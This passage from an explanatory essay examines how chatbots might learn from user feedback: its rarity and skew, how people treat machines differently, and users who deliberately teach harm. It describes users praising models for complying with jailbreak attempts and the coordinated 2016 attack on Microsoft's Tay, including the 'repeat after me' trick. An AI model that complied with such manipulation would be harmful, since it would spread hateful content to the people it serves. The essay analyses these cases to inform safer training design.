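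With the categories, the model flagged 134 passages, 58 of them correctly, and missed 43 of the 101 real cases. Some of the mistakes are debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked, got a general answer, and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model labeled this a request for clarification, while the human reader labeled it a new question.

The method produced 173,859 pieces of feedback from the whole LMSYS dataset. If the share that is real is the same as in the test, about 75,000 of them are real.

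Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, set a harder test. They took 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, and labelled every user message after the first. Two of the authors labelled about half the conversations independently and agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.74 for sorting messages into praise, complaint or neither, and 0.60 for the finer categories. Feedback was very common in the longer conversations. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages contained some, and so did almost every message from the fifth onwards. (The LMSYS conversations were ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback, so they can't show how common it is there.)

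OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then labelled the same messages. It put 30% of them in the correct one of the three groups with the 2024 prompt, and 55% with a new prompt that included worked examples. For the finer categories, it was correct 22% and 49% of the time. Even with the new prompt, only 30% of the messages it labelled as complaints were complaints, and only 26% of those it labelled as praise were praise. With the 2024 prompt, the figure for praise was higher, at 70%, but the sample contains so little praise that a handful of messages could change either figure.

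These were small models from 2024 and earlier, and a current one would probably do better. But it could not agree with people much more often than they agree with each other, and people disagree about cases like the user who wanted the chatbot on his own computer.

### How often users correct and how often they praise

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, counted the messages in WildChat, using GPT-4o to sort them.

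| Type of user message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Re-attempt with feedback | 26.51% |
| Re-attempt without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise | 1.25% |

The figures seem to cover only conversations in which the user wrote more than once. If first requests make up 27% of messages, these conversations average 3.7 messages each, compared with about 2.5 across WildChat.

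Feedback becomes more common as a conversation goes on. After the fifth turn, 83.15% of user messages are re-attempts with feedback, presumably because the people who got what they wanted have left. These messages average 272 characters, compared with 725 for a first request.

"Re-attempt with feedback" is a broad category, however. It includes a user who asked for a 2,000-word essay and then complained, "i said 2000 + word", which is clearly feedback. It also includes a user who asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then asked how its social classes see the habit. Jin and colleagues count this as feedback because it reveals what the user cares about, but the user could just as well have been asking their next question. Such cases were hard to classify because the prompt gave GPT-4o the user's first request and the later message, but not the chatbot's answer. The true share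 of complaints and corrections may therefore be well below 26.51%.

Praise is much easier to recognise, but it is rare, at 1.25%. There are about 21 re-attempts with feedback for every expression of thanks. In the LMSYS feedback, complaints outnumber praise by about 15 to 1. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because users get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but gain nothing by thanking it. Jin and colleagues add that satisfied users often end the conversation without comment.

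### What rare praise does to training

The simplest way to train on feedback is to have the model imitate the answers that users praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues got 8,448 such answers to train on from a million LMSYS conversations, after setting a fifth aside. They also wanted to use complaints, but had to discard most of them to keep complaints and praise in balance. With 15 complaints for every piece of praise, a reward model could learn almost nothing and still be right 94% of the time by always predicting a complaint.

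Praise is also hard to label accurately because it is rare. Suppose an excellent labeller catches 90% of real praise and wrongly flags only 2% of other messages. In 10,000 messages with 125 pieces of praise, it would find about 113 of them and wrongly flag about 197 other messages, so only 36% of the messages it labelled as praise would be praise. The same 2% error rate would reduce accuracy far less for a category that made up a quarter of all messages.

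Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the answers users had praised, and GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of the untrained model 78% of the time. When they trained it instead on the same number of randomly chosen answers from LMSYS, GPT-4 preferred it 75% of the time. Two other automatic graders found gaps of four and six points between the two trained versions. Most of the gain seems to have come from showing the model what a chat looks like rather than from the users' approval.

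Since users rarely give praise, engineers have to learn mostly from complaints. A complaint without a correction rules out only one answer. The answers that people were happy with are mostly missing from the feedback, so the model gets little evidence about what it should keep doing.

### What users applaud

The little praise users give can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity scorer to rate 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 random ones from each dataset. In both datasets, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read some of them and found users praising the chatbot for complying with improper requests that it might have refused.

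Many of the praised answers in LMSYS came from conversations where users were trying to get around the model's safety training and used praise to encourage it to go further. Some people also teach chatbots harmful things on purpose, which calls for separate defences. Requests that led to praised answers in LMSYS scored 0.181 on a standard scale of how specific, complex and realistic a request is, against 0.311 for random requests. In WildChat they scored slightly above random, at 0.331 against 0.314, mainly because so many were creative.

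The difference in toxicity is small, and it depends on which messages GPT-4o-mini labelled as praise. The accuracy test suggests that most of them weren't really praise. If so, the sample mixes praise with ordinary messages, and the true difference could be larger than the measured one. It could also be smaller, if GPT-4o-mini tended to mistake some feature of toxic conversations for praise.

Users mostly complained because the answer was poor, not because the model had refused. The models refused in fewer than 3% of the sampled cases, and about as often before praise as before complaints.

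### Whether complaints lead to better answers

Liu and colleagues tested whether a complaint contains information that a good model couldn't infer without it. They gave GPT-4o-mini the user's request, the old answer and the complaint, and had it write a better answer. They also had it write a fresh answer from the request alone. A reward model then scored both. The answer that used the complaint won only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat, even though the reward model was given the complaint. When the reward model wasn't given the complaint, the figures fell to 19% and 9%.

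They then trained two small models on 20,000 answers of each kind. MT-Bench has 80 short questions that people wrote as a test, while WildBench uses longer, more demanding requests from real users. In the table, "fresh" means new answers to randomly chosen requests, and "feedback" means answers that took a complaint into account.

| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, fresh | MT-Bench, feedback | WildBench, fresh | WildBench, feedback |
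|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Feedback helped in three of the four comparisons on the short questions and hurt in all four on the demanding ones. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before any of this training, so training on feedback left it worse than it started. Liu and colleagues plausibly suggest that users in WildBench tend to state exactly what they want, and that a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

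*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also turns feedback from chats into training examples, and reports clear gains on standard benchmarks and in a test that gives the grader a checklist. So the mixed results may depend on the method.

### The reply

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lay in the grading rather than the feedback. They took 1,000 real cases in which a user had complained and had two models revise the old answer, both with and without the complaint. An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person, then read the complaint and decided whether each revision had dealt with it. Including the complaint raised the rate of fixed problems from 70% to 89% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

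When the judge compared the two revisions directly, without seeing the complaint, it tended to prefer the one made without feedback. In the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, the results differed by model. For the large model, the judge preferred the fixed answer 34% of the time and the unfixed answer 63% of the time. For the small model, the figures were 54% and 41%. The rest were ties.

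To check this in cases where they knew the truth, the researchers also deliberately damaged good answers. In one example, they cut the last few words from a command meant to delete a database's inactive users, so that it deleted every user. They ran 2,000 such cases with simulated feedback.

| | Without feedback | With feedback | Judge prefers the fixed answer when only feedback fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
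| Real complaints, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors, small model | 49% | 81% | 81% |

The kind of feedback also mattered. The small model fixed 81% of planted errors when the feedback gave the remedy, 66% when it only described the problem, and 60% when it only said the answer was wrong. This fits the idea that corrections are more useful than complaints alone, though being told only that the answer was wrong still helped more than getting no feedback.

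A judge seems more likely to miss errors that it could not have found by itself. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, it picked the fixed answer 88% of the time for problems it could solve without help, and 72% of the time for problems where it had needed feedback. The judge picked a good answer over a damaged copy at least 96% of the time, so it can detect errors in some comparisons. But once a model has rewritten both answers, the error is one difference among many. Revisions without feedback tended to improve the style, and the judge favored answers with better style.

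This is a good argument, and the planted errors support it well, but the real complaints support it much less. When people checked a sample of the verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed, agreement was strong for planted errors, with a kappa of 0.81, but kappa was only 0.24 for real complaints. It seems likely that this is because nobody can reliably say whether an answer has satisfied "make them creative". Kappa can also be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, but the verdicts on real complaints were, if anything, more evenly split than those on planted errors.

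Both main results for real users depend on those verdicts. The rise from 70% to 89% is a count of them, and the 34% depends on them because they determined which cases "only feedback had fixed". If many were wrong, the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other answer. The test is also a little unfair, because it asks whether an answer deals with the complaint, which the model had read before writing only one of the two revisions. It shows that models can act on feedback, but not that the new answer is better in other ways.

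The reply also doesn't fully explain what Liu and colleagues found. Their reward model was given the complaint, and the version with feedback still failed to win. This could be because their feedback version started from the old answer, often a poor one from Vicuna, while the rival version started from scratch. In the 2026 experiment, both versions started from the old answer, so feedback was the only difference between them, which makes it the better test of what feedback adds. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train any models in 2026, so their results don't overturn the losses on WildBench. GPT-4 graded those benchmarks and may have had the same blind spot, but nobody has shown that it did.

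On this evidence, feedback probably helps a model, especially a weak one, correct its current answer. It is still unclear whether training on these corrections makes the model better for later users.

### Feedback for everyone and feedback for one person

Feedback from one user might not help the next, partly because the next user may want something else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The correction is clear, but a model that learned from it might start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta.

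Complaints are especially misleading here because satisfied people don't make them. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a pasta recipe and get one with cheese. Thirty of them are vegan, and 20 of those ask for a change. The 970 who aren't vegan are happy with the recipe and say nothing, so every correction in the log is a request for a vegan version.

The 2026 study therefore filtered the feedback first. The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash to classify each comment as general if it would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% of the comments as general. A human reviewer checked 165 of the model's classifications, agreed with 86.1%, disagreed with 7.3%, and didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

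The filter's instructions classify factual errors, faulty logic, safety problems and missing information as general, and matters of taste as personal. "Make it shorter" is one of their examples of a personal comment, so the filter would discard Marta's message. That may be right for a single message. But if thousands of café owners all asked for shorter replies, their requests together would show what café owners want, and the filter would miss this because it judges each comment separately.

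Users' tastes vary a lot, even on how long an answer should be. Jin and colleagues used a language model to summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users. According to these summaries, 36.0% wanted concise answers, 49.9% wanted full ones with background, and 14.1% had no clear preference. If a company chose one length for everybody, at least 36% of these users would get a length they didn't want.

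The filter mostly keeps feedback about whether an answer was correct, so it can discard evidence of people's values. For example, it removes the user's vegan request, which may express a conviction about animals that she would stand by on reflection. A company could keep such comments out of the model's weights and put them in her persona instead, where they affect only her own answers. It would still have to guess what they meant, since she might be cooking for a vegan guest.

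### Users who say nothing

All of this research depends on people who write back. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to estimate what happens with everyone else. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, and it found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong. In 12% the failure was plainly visible, and the rest were mixed.

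Part of that 79% follows from the definition. In 63% of the conversations the user wrote only one message, so they had no later chance to complain. In the longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. That is probably the fairer number, but a company relying on complaints would still miss half the failures in those conversations.

Potts and Sudhof also replayed 2,000 single requests to four newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were invisible. The drop is informative, but the high share of invisible failures was almost guaranteed, because a replay has no user who could object.

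AI models also did the labelling, and they assigned the final labels from a list of signals in each conversation, without access to the conversation itself. Two models that worked this way agreed 94% of the time on whether and how a conversation had failed. But both were given the same list, so mistakes in it could easily have misled them both.

Potts and Sudhof call the most common type of invisible failure the "walkaway", where the user abruptly leaves. In the log, this can look the same as a satisfied user leaving.

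Users often accept a wrong answer that the chatbot gives with full confidence, and they don't complain because they don't know it is wrong. Failures are most often visible in software development, where the code fails to run and the user often knows enough to say why. In creative writing, the chatbot more often misses what the user wanted, and neither side mentions it. A system that learns from complaints will therefore get much more feedback from programmers than from people who needed help because they couldn't check the answer themselves.

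Researchers themselves exclude some users when they filter training data. Jin and colleagues dropped everyone who wrote in a language other than English, had fewer than three conversations, or gave little meaningful feedback. These rules make the data cleaner, but 47% of the messages in WildChat are not in English, and the feedback rule excludes quiet users.

A company can correct for some of this by weighting. If programmers report 30% of the failures they meet and beginners report 3%, it could count each complaint from a beginner ten times. This works only if the beginners who report failures have the same troubles as those who don't. The company would also need to know the two reporting rates, which it can't get from the complaints alone. Weighting can't make up for a group of people who never complain, because there are no complaints to multiply.

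## Allowing for how people behave when they know they are talking to software

If people talk to software differently from how they talk to each other, even a complete and perfectly labelled record of their messages to it gives a skewed picture of them. Marta typed "shorter, and stop grovelling" to the chatbot, perhaps because there was nobody to offend. She might have told a human copywriter that the draft was lovely but a bit long.

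Two kinds of awareness could skew it. Marta knows that she is talking to a machine, which can change how polite, generous or frank she is. She may also know that the company trains on her chats, which gives her a reason to reward whatever she wants the machine to do in future. The two don't always go together. Someone who has never opened the privacy settings may know only that she is talking to a machine, while someone who messages a friend through an app that trains on messages may know only about the training. Experiments that varied the two separately suggest that they distort behaviour in different ways.

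### Choices that train a machine

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments on what people do when they know their choices will train an AI. All five use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often turn down less than about 30% of the total.

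*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) describes two experiments of this kind. In the first, 213 people played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI partner and half with a human. The offers ranged from 1 to 6 dollars out of 10. The researchers told 110 of the players that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam icon and a caption reminded them of this in every round. The other 103 heard nothing about training.

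The players who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of 3 dollars or less than the other group did, while both groups treated better offers alike. But refusing 3 dollars cost a player at most 15 cents, because the researchers paid only 5% of the player's earnings from one randomly chosen round.

A player who expects to face the AI later has a selfish reason to teach it fairness. In the second experiment, some players therefore trained an AI that only other people would face. They rejected unfair offers about as often as players training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups rejected more than players who weren't training an AI. TRIADS, the institute at Washington University in St. Louis that funded the work, describes another version in which nobody in the study would face the AI, with much the same result. The effect also persisted when the researchers removed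 the webcam icon, which might have made players feel watched, according to Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

### What a learner would get wrong

The statistical model that Treiman and colleagues fitted to the second experiment gives a rough idea of how far this could mislead a machine. For an offer of $x$ dollars, the log-odds $L$ that a typical player accepts are approximately

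$$L_{\text{ordinary}}=a+2.03\,(x-3.5)$$

$$L_{\text{training}}=a-1.69+2.28\,(x-3.5)$$

The second line is for players who trained an AI for themselves. The probability of accepting is $1/(1+e^{-L})$, and $a$ stands for how readily an ordinary player accepts a middling offer. (This reading assumes that the model measures offers from the middle of the range, 3.50 dollars, which fits the pattern of results.)

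Suppose an ordinary player is equally likely to accept or reject 2.50 dollars, which makes $a$ equal to 2.03. She then accepts a 3-dollar offer 73% of the time, but only 31% of the time when she is training an AI, and training raises her break-even offer to about 3.35 dollars. A system that learned only from players who were training an AI would predict that most people refuse 3 dollars, when most normally accept it. The 2.50-dollar starting point is invented, but other plausible values give a shift of similar size. The first experiment implies a shift of only about 26 cents, so the direction of the error is better established than its size.

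Government Technology reports that players who came back two or three days later still played as they had when they were training an AI, although the researchers had told them explicitly that they no longer were. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as a habit, though the original session had lasted only about five minutes. A company that wanted a baseline of choices made without any mention of training would therefore need a group who had never seen its training notice. If it only turned the notice off, people who had seen it earlier would still show some altered behaviour.

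### Whether people think about what they are teaching

These players may not have had much of a plan. The researchers didn't ask people about their motives, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. Kool suggests that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that players "could just be taking the easy way out".

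Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, tested this in three more experiments by reversing the AI's role. The AI would now learn to respond to offers, and people would make offers to it in a follow-up session. A calculating player who expected to make offers in that session should accept unfair offers now, because she would earn money and teach the AI to accept her low offers later. Players who were training the AI rejected unfair offers anyway, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

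The result rules out a careful plan to earn as much as possible. It is weaker evidence that people didn't deliberate at all, since someone could think hard and decide she would rather live with fair machines than make a few extra cents.

An earlier experiment makes it less clear how much people care about others whom the AI will affect. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), one player made 30 choices between two ways of splitting money with a partner who had no say. An algorithm then learned from those choices and made one more decision on the player's behalf. Players were no more generous when told that their choices would also train an algorithm for a future pair, even if they had a stake in that pair's earnings. They chose equal splits more often only when they had such a stake and also ran a 50% risk of having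 their own future payoff swapped with their partner's.

That seems to conflict with the finding that players gave up money to train an AI for strangers. But everyone in the experiment by Klockmann and colleagues knew they were training an algorithm, so we can't tell from it what effect that knowledge alone has. Rejecting an insulting offer also punishes the person who made it, which may be satisfying in a way that making a generous split is not. Some of what looked like concern for strangers in the ultimatum game may have been anger that training the AI gave players a good excuse to act on.

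### Behaviour to copy and behaviour to ask for

Whether any of this counts as a bias depends on what the company wants to learn. Treiman gives the example of people who drive more carefully than usual when they help train a self-driving car. She suggests that in a city where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that had learned to drive perfectly might be more dangerous than one that drove like the locals. The car needs data on ordinary driving to predict what other drivers will do, but the careful driving may be better evidence of how people think a car should behave.

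The same goes for chatbots. If Marta knew that her click would shape the replies of every café owner, she might reward the frank draft and still post the curt one. Her click would then misrepresent what she wanted that night but come closer to her values. Treiman and colleagues' work on intuition suggests that this may not always happen, because people may teach what first feels right rather than what they would stand by on reflection.

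People are probably most aware that they are training a system when they give button feedback, so deliberate teaching is most likely there. But people can also send behavioural signals deliberately. Treiman told Government Technology that she swipes quickly past some videos so that social media algorithms will show her fewer of them.

### How people treat a machine as a partner

Economists have used similar games to study the separate effect of knowing who or what the partner is. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment. In its main part, 2,905 people played five short games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for the other player, who was always a real person and bore the consequences.

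People still treated their partners worse when ChatGPT made the decisions. They trusted the partner 74% of the time when a human decided and 62% when ChatGPT did. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect, cooperation fell from 56% to 49%. Their average offer in the ultimatum game fell from 4.81 to 4.53. The effect was no smaller when people had answered questions about themselves so that ChatGPT could decide as they would.

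When players couldn't tell whether a human or ChatGPT had decided, they behaved about as they did towards humans, even though they expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT quite often. So trust and generosity seem to fall when people are certain they are facing a machine, as users of an ordinary chatbot always are.

People also treat a machine differently depending on who benefits. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) asked Americans to choose repeatedly between a selfish split of money and a more generous one. They varied only the partner and what happened to the partner's money.

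| Partner | Generous choices |
|---|---|
| A human | 30% |
| A machine whose earnings go to another participant | 24% |
| A machine whose earnings go to its programmer | 24% |
| A machine, with no information about its earnings | 14% |
| A machine that keeps its earnings | 13% |
| A machine whose earnings go to nobody | 9% |

People who knew nothing about who would get the machine's earnings behaved as if no human would. Von Schenk and colleagues compared their answers with those from a second survey and conclude that people form such beliefs in a self-serving way. Of the 160 earlier studies they reviewed, 132 had told participants nothing about the machine's earnings, so some of the selfishness in those studies may come from this omission.

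It is less clear whether people tolerate more unfairness from a machine. Whitehead's *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* reports an experiment at University College Dublin in which people were more likely to accept 10 cents out of a dollar from an AI than from a human. But Treiman and colleagues found no clear difference in either of their 2023 experiments, possibly because the human and AI partners both appeared only as simple outlines. If the Dublin result is right, a machine that learned from how people respond to its offers would underestimate how much they mind unfairness. If people knew their responses were training the machine, that would lead to the opposite mistake, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

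These games measure how people treat the machine itself. Their results suggest that a company shouldn't estimate Marta's patience or generosity from the way she treats a chatbot. They are much less relevant to judging whether she cares about fairness to her guests, since she can express that while being rude to the software. The risk is greatest for AI agents that bargain or make arrangements for someone else, because users may forget that a person is at the other end.

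### Americans, Japanese and the same machine

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) reports on 600 people in Japan who played two games that 604 people in the United States had played in an earlier study. In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player can choose 70 points each, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. The researchers told participants with an AI partner that the AI was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do.

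| Who cooperated | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Second player in the trust game, with a human | 75% | 66% |
| Second player in the trust game, with an AI | 34% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with a human | 49% | 41% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, with an AI | 36% | 42% |

The Americans who exploited a cooperative AI felt little guilt about taking the money. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, while Japanese players rated theirs at 2.5. Distrust doesn't explain the Americans' behavior. In the trust game, 83% of the second players expected the AI to cooperate, and they made their own choice after learning that it had.

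A company that compared the two countries only by how people treat its AI would rank them in the wrong order. In the trust game, the Japanese players were far more cooperative with the AI, at 56% against 34% for the Americans. Towards other humans, the Americans were slightly more cooperative, if there was any real difference.

In the trust game, the Japanese players cooperated less with the AI than with humans, by 10 percentage points, and a sample of this size can't rule out a real gap. The claim that people in Japan treat machines just like humans is therefore less well supported than the narrower claim that the gap is smaller there than in the United States. Karpus and colleagues also collected the Japanese data in the summer of 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when few of the players could have had much experience of talking to an AI.

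A newer laboratory study from Osaka, *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), found more mixed results. People bargained over 100 points with another person or with a GPT-based agent. The two sides could make up to three offers in total, and the points lost value with each round of delay. People offered less to the AI than to other humans. They accepted unfair offers from humans and from the AI about equally often, but they accepted more of them from the AI if its earnings might go to another participant.

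Fu and colleagues' result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. An offer in a bargaining game is partly a guess about what the other side will accept, so people may have offered the AI less because they thought it would accept less. The second player in the trust game doesn't have to make such a guess. Still, it would be rash to use the 2021 data to justify building a rule about "Japanese users" into a training system, and just as rash to apply one correction to users everywhere.

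### How people write to chatbots

People's language changes too. The best-known early study is *Real conversations with artificial intelligence* (2015), in which Hill, Ford and Farreras compared 100 conversations with Cleverbot, a popular chatbot at the time, to 100 instant-messaging conversations between people. People sent the chatbot more but shorter messages, used a narrower vocabulary and swore more.

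Cleverbot was a toy that often replied with nonsense, and many people used it to see what it would say, which probably explains some of the swearing. The two sets of conversations also came from different people with different purposes. The study shows that messages to a chatbot can be a poor sample of how people talk, but its figures shouldn't be applied to people who ask a modern assistant for help with a tax form.

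In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Zhang and Yu compared how customers write to current chatbots and to human agents, and found differences in grammar, politeness and variety of words. A model trained on conversations between people may therefore handle the blunter fragments that people type to software badly. If a company instead trains a model on chatbot conversations and treats curtness as displeasure, it may see complaints where users were only trying to type less.

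Curtness can also hide differences between people. A customer who is polite to other people and one who is rude to them might both type only "shorter" to a chatbot, because neither sees any point in courtesy towards a program. A persona drawn from those messages would describe them as the same sort of person. Researchers can't use WildChat or LMSYS to tell them apart, since neither collection contains the same people's messages to other humans.

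Some people are more open with software than with another person. In *It's only a computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had people talk about themselves to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed the interviewer was automated were less afraid to disclose things, less concerned with making a good impression, and more open in showing sadness than those who believed a person was controlling it. This openness could be very useful to a system that tries to learn values, because people may tell it about a fear or a debt that they would hide from a human interviewer.

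But people can also be less honest when they don't feel judged. Treiman and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, in which people were more likely to cheat in a coin-tossing task when they reported the result to a machine than to a human. The two findings could both be explained if people worry less about what a machine thinks of them, because they would then admit more embarrassing truths and lie more when lying benefits them. A user may therefore be franker than usual about her depression but less reliable about why she deserves a refund.

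### Lee Luda and speakers who did not know

One way to avoid both kinds of awareness is to learn from people who have neither. Scatter Lab, a company in Seoul, did this by building a chatbot from private conversations between people. The chatbot, Lee Luda, had the character of a 20-year-old student and launched on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. More than 750,000 people talked to it within about three weeks, and many found it strikingly natural.

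The conversations came mainly from Science of Love, an app where people uploaded their chats from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, to find out how much affection a partner felt for them. These users and their partners, who hadn't used the app, wrote the messages to each other without knowing that a chatbot would reuse their lines.

Scatter Lab withdrew the chatbot in January 2021, after it made hateful remarks about minorities and users began to suspect that private details were appearing in its replies. In April, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then just over 90,000 US dollars. The commission found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 people without proper consent, and had not removed or encrypted names, phone numbers and addresses during development. The chatbot chose its replies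 from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties, so a stranger could receive a sentence that one of these women had sent to her boyfriend.

Scatter Lab's privacy policy had mentioned the development of new services, but the commission decided that people had not agreed to help build a chatbot by signing in to an app about relationships. A notice that people take in may change how they behave, as it did in the ultimatum game, while one that nobody takes in keeps behaviour natural only because it fails to inform them.

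The trade-off is less severe if the company asks for consent after the conversation. People could look through their old messages, remove what they don't want to share and donate the rest. The messages would be natural because people wrote them before they were asked to share them. But everyone in the conversation, including the partner, would have to agree, and those who agreed would probably have less to hide than those who refused. People would also likely remove the quarrels and confessions that show most about what they care about.

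### Correcting for awareness

A company could instead accept that its users know what they are talking to and try to estimate the effect. In the noisy-choice formula, it would replace a user's utility for an option $c$ with

$$U_{\text{shown}}(c)=U(c)+m\,D_m(c)+t\,D_t(c)$$

Here $m$ is 1 if she knows her partner is a machine, $t$ is 1 if she has the training in mind, and each is 0 otherwise. $D_m$ and $D_t$ are the amounts by which each kind of awareness changes the option's appeal to her.

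In a chatbot's own logs, $m$ is always 1, so the company can estimate only the sum $U+D_m$, however many chats it collects, just as it couldn't separate Nadia's liking for truth from her weakness for praise. The value of $t$ does vary between users, but the company can't see it directly. People who have opted out of training make a poor comparison group, because the company usually can't use their chats and because opting out shows that they think about training more than most users do.

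So the estimate has to come from outside the logs, and a company would have to use it carefully. In the trust game, 34% of American second players cooperated with an AI and 75% with a human, a difference of 1.76 in log-odds. Suppose an engineer added this difference to the log-odds for Japanese players, 56% of whom cooperated with an AI. She would predict that 88% of them cooperate with humans. The true figure was 66%, so making no correction would have been more accurate. The correction has to fit the people and the situation, and it should include a margin of error.

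Data from conversations with both humans and chatbots would help. A company could pay volunteers to do the same tasks with a human assistant and with a chatbot, and compare what they ask for and complain about. Zhang and Yu found that models trained on a mixture of writing styles did better than models trained on one style, though that helps a model understand people without correcting what it infers about their values.

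The experiment by Dvorak and colleagues suggests another design, in which volunteers could agree in advance that some replies will come from a person and some from a model, without knowing which. The company would have their consent, and if they behaved as the players in the experiment did, they would treat the unknown partner much like a human. This design addresses only the effect of knowing that the partner is software, since the volunteers would still know they were in a study.

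The company can also ask people what they meant. After Marta clicked the thumbs-up, the chatbot could have asked whether she wanted replies like this for everyone, for herself, or only this once. If she had chosen "only this once", the company could have kept the click from changing the weights or her persona. The question has to come after the feedback, because asking beforehand would make her think about the training while she was choosing.

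Asking a user a question later still affects what she does next. The players kept rejecting unfair offers days after their training had ended, which is a reason to ask only a small random share of users and compare their later behaviour with that of users who were never asked. The answers would also help only with people who are willing to say what they are doing, since someone who wants to teach the model something harmful can claim to be helping.

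## Screening out users who teach harmful things on purpose

Some users deliberately try to teach chatbots harmful things, and a company that trains on conversations has to filter out what they teach while keeping what it can learn from everyone else. The best-known warning is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist and sexist messages and denied the Holocaust. The evidence that Tay learned bad values from its users is weaker than it seems, although people often cite it as an example of this.

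### What happened to Tay

Microsoft gave Tay the character of a 19-year-old American. It hoped to repeat the success of Xiaoice, its chatbot in China, which had handled tens of millions of conversations since 2014 without a major incident. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Microsoft built Tay's speech from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. Tay was also supposed to learn from the people it talked to. One of its developers said that the more you talked to Tay, the better it would get at speaking to you (quoted in Walker, 2016).

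While it was briefly online, Tay gained over 50,000 followers and posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). That is about 100 tweets a minute, far too many for anyone to check before they went out. Microsoft had prepared safe, fixed answers for a few sensitive subjects, such as the 2014 killing of Eric Garner by New York police.

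According to a later report in the AI Incident Database, an archive of AI failures, someone posted a link to Tay's account on the anonymous message board 4chan a few hours after the launch and urged people to flood the account with racist and misogynistic language. People also found that if they told Tay to "repeat after me", it would post whatever they typed next.

Microsoft's explanation of Tay's inappropriate responses changed within two days. Its first statement, quoted by Ingram (2016), was "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." In another statement, it blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (DW, *A racist machine*). On 25 March, Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and said that a coordinated attack had exploited a vulnerability. Unlike the first statement, this last explanation does not imply that Tay had learned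 anything.

Microsoft put Tay back online by accident on 30 March. It tweeted about smoking cannabis, got stuck replying to itself, and went offline permanently. Microsoft released a successor, Zo, in December.

### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

A reporter who searched Tay's tweets found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had told it to say, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. A chatbot can repeat users' words on command without learning anything. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that Tay did so because of a fixed rule from an open-source chatbot library, and that Microsoft should have removed it before the launch. Microsoft never confirmed this, and it isn't publicly known whether the company built the function in or Tay learned it.

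Some of the offensive tweets were not copies. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered, "It was made up". Tay could have learned this from hostile users that day, or it could have produced the answer from its original data by matching patterns without understanding them, since "it was made up" is a stock phrase that fits thousands of questions.

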